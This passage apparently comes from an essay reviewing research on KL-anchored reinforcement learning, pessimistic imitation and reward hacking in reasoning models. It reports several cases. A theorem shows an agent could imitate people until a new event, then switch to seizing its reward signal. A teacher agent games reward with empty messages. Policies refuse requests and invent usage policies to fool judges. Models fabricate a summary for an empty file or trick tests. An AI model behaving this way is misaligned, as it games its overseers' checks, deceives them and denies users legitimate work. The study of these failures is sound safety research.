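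The counterexample needs only one yes-or-no choice. Suppose people never press a certain button, and an imitator trained on their behavior presses it once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.001, so the imitator is excellent by the standard of ordinary training. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But that agent sometimes presses the button, which people never do, so its divergence from the people is infinite.

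An optimizer can greatly amplify this error in the imitator. If the reward model gives a high score to pressing the button, an agent can press it half the time with a KL divergence from the imitator of 2.76 *nats* (the unit when using natural logarithms). A quantilizer with the same imitator as its base distribution could press it 10% of the time with q = 0.01.

Cohen and colleagues argue that more data or a better imitator would not entirely remove such errors, because even an ideal predictor has to leave some probability on behavior its demonstrators would never show, particularly in situations it has not seen before. Their ideal predictor is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that could be generating the data. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and then shifts weight toward programs that predict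 the data well.

Their main theorem concerns the first time some event E happens. For any target below the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, there is a policy that exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than:

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it, U is the agent's utility function, and v is the target. ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The small constant d covers the code for a search procedure and a few other steps. The last term is the hardest to interpret, but it is small when v can be chosen to make the product a simple number.

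The proof compares pairs of programs:

1. Take any program that might describe the people's behavior.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that exceeds the target and follows it.
3. The second program is longer by at most the sum above, which we can call Δ bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Before E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.

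When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that start optimizing. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing policy does, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

This bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long, and does not depend on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data help only because simple events that have already happened no longer count as new. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate people using almost none of its KL budget until something new happened, then use the rest to switch to a different policy. The switch would be dangerous if near-maximal reward required something like taking control of the reward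 signal, which Cohen and colleagues think is plausible.

A cap on the density ratio does much better here than a limit on KL divergence. Suppose the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a billion (30 bits). A quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.1 would make the switch with a probability of at most about one in 100 million, while an agent with the same KL divergence of 2.3 nats could make it with a probability of about 13%. However, nobody has a practical way to quantilize over whole lifetimes.

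Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. An agent with a limit on that distance gains most by moving all the permitted probability to the highest-utility actions, even if people never take them. This happens even when the imitation of people is perfect.

### A teacher who says nothing

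Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open model then close to the state of the art, without fine-tuning. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent anchored to Mixtral wrote the teacher's. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

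A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was too strong for it to learn anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation and built the limit into the network.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher often led to an empty reply, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and empty messages left room for more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the budget on the first few messages. Later empty messages used very little, because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue.

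GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations. The first number in each cell is how often it chose the first teacher named in the column heading.

| Question | 20 nats or Mixtral | 10 nats or Mixtral | 20 nats or 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% / 88.7% | 15.3% / 84.7% | 17.7% / 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% / 96.0% | 29.0% / 71.0% | 14.3% / 85.7% |

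Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total KL budget left empty messages about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20, even though halving the average budget per token should have tightened the anchor. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. Small differences per action also added up to large changes in outcome in the insulin simulator.

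A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior that makes up one in 22,000 of the imitator's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations stay silent that often when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people than from the imitator. This is a guess, because they did not measure how often teachers respond this way in Mixtral's training data.

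The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small penalty. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple to describe, since silence is simple whether or not it earns a high reward. Cohen and colleagues also say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The harm in this experiment was that the teacher was rude. Whether a more capable model would wait for a new event and then switch to a dangerous plan remains a theoretical question.

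### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the models of a person that fit the data. The paper's imitator instead takes the *lowest* probability that any plausible model gives each action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person what to do.

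| | Keep the dose steady | Raise it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the clinician | 100% | 0% | |
| Model B | 99% | 1% | |
| Model C | 95% | 5% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 95% | 0% | 5% |

If the true model of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, which closes the gap in the button example. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an agent with a finite KL limit can't do it either. A parameter sets how readily the imitator drops unlikely models, and if it is set to drop them rarely enough, then with high probability the true model is never dropped.

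The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. In a toy example, it recommends restaurants for a travel agency whose clients leave if the recommendations don't match their tastes. It starts with about half a million possible models of the employee it imitates. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

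Pessimistic imitation is closely related to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, since both guard against the worst case that the data allow. An offline algorithm lowers the estimated value of an action when the outcome is uncertain, while the pessimistic imitator lowers the probability of an action when it is uncertain whether a person would take it. The difference matters when the reward is wrong. In the earlier insulin example, extra data reduced VI-LCB's uncertainty about the flawed proxy, so it chose the dangerous dose. Extra data would bring the pessimistic imitator closer to the clinicians, who give that dose 0.1% of the time.

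But the remedy corrects only the imitator, not the weakness of KL limits. In that example, a KL limit of 2.30 nats allowed the dangerous dose 42% of the time even though the clinicians' probabilities were known exactly. A KL limit protects best against actions people never take. Protecting against harmful actions that people occasionally take would also require a cap on the density ratio or a much tighter KL limit.

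No one has built the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues say that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list of plausible models, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The system also needs people available to answer its questions, and staying close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass people.

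*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that already runs on real models. It combines several models and either produces an output or abstains, with risk comparable to that of the safest models. This works only if the safe models overlap enough in what they would produce. The researchers tested it on artificial distributions and image generation, not as an anchor for reinforcement learning.

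### Whether developers still use the anchor

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues could describe all the leading language models as KL-anchored. Since then, many developers have turned to *reasoning training*, in which a model writes out long solutions and a program checks the final answer. Some published methods for this training still use an anchor, while others omit it.

Several methods for training reasoning models keep the anchor, as a KL penalty against a reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this penalty in the training objective it gives for DeepSeek-R1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls such penalties a key ingredient of reasoning training, and *iGRPO* (2026) applies one to every token.

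Others drop the penalty, partly for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, leaves it out because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps a policy where a learned reward model is reliable, and that removing it saves memory and computation. A program that checks answers does not need the policy to stay within such a region, so developers may see less need for an anchor.

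Some methods keep a KL penalty but update the reference during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a recent version of the policy as the reference in one of its comparison methods, and training collapsed without this penalty when rewards were sparse. Such a penalty stabilizes training but does not keep the policy close to human behavior. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments that periodically reset the reference to the current policy. In theory, k stages of this are equivalent to a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. The resets nevertheless led to a significantly higher true reward than training in one stage, so the path of training matters as well as the policy's final distance from the original reference.

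These papers show that the anchor has become optional, but not how often the largest companies use it in their own products.

A penalty may also bring no visible benefit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on scores from smaller judge models and treated a stronger judge's scores as the true reward. They left out the KL penalty by default because they did not see it improve performance. When the training judge scored answers directly, its scores for the trained models rose, but the stronger judge's scores eventually fell.

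In the same experiments, policies trained by judges that reason before scoring learned to fool the stronger judge as well. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment praising the refusal. One small model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, with such outputs. Hardly anyone would answer a request for a story this way.

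With a pass/fail reward, a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so these answers keep the relative frequencies they had under the anchor. If the anchor solves a programming task properly 20% of the time and tricks the tests 2% of the time, then in theory even a very weak penalty limits tricks to about 9% of answers. A quantilizer with q = 0.22 would give the same result. Without a penalty, the reward does not favor either kind of accepted answer, so the mix depends on the details of training.

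Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the anchor. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits the size of a policy's change but not its direction, so hacking is sure to stay rare only if it is rare under the anchor and the permitted change is small. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty sometimes made hacks less common than under the anchor. A strong penalty undid this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

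Reasoning training seems to make models exploit flawed objectives more often. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every answer has the right format. A model exploits this if it invents a summary for the empty file.

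In all four pairs of open models tested before and after reasoning training, the rate of exploitation was higher after, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, since some of the models without that training struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

The comparison tests reasoning training as a whole and does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, so the increase can't be attributed to missing anchors. One of the four trained models, DeepSeek-R1, had a KL penalty in its objective, and its rate of exploitation still rose by 56%.
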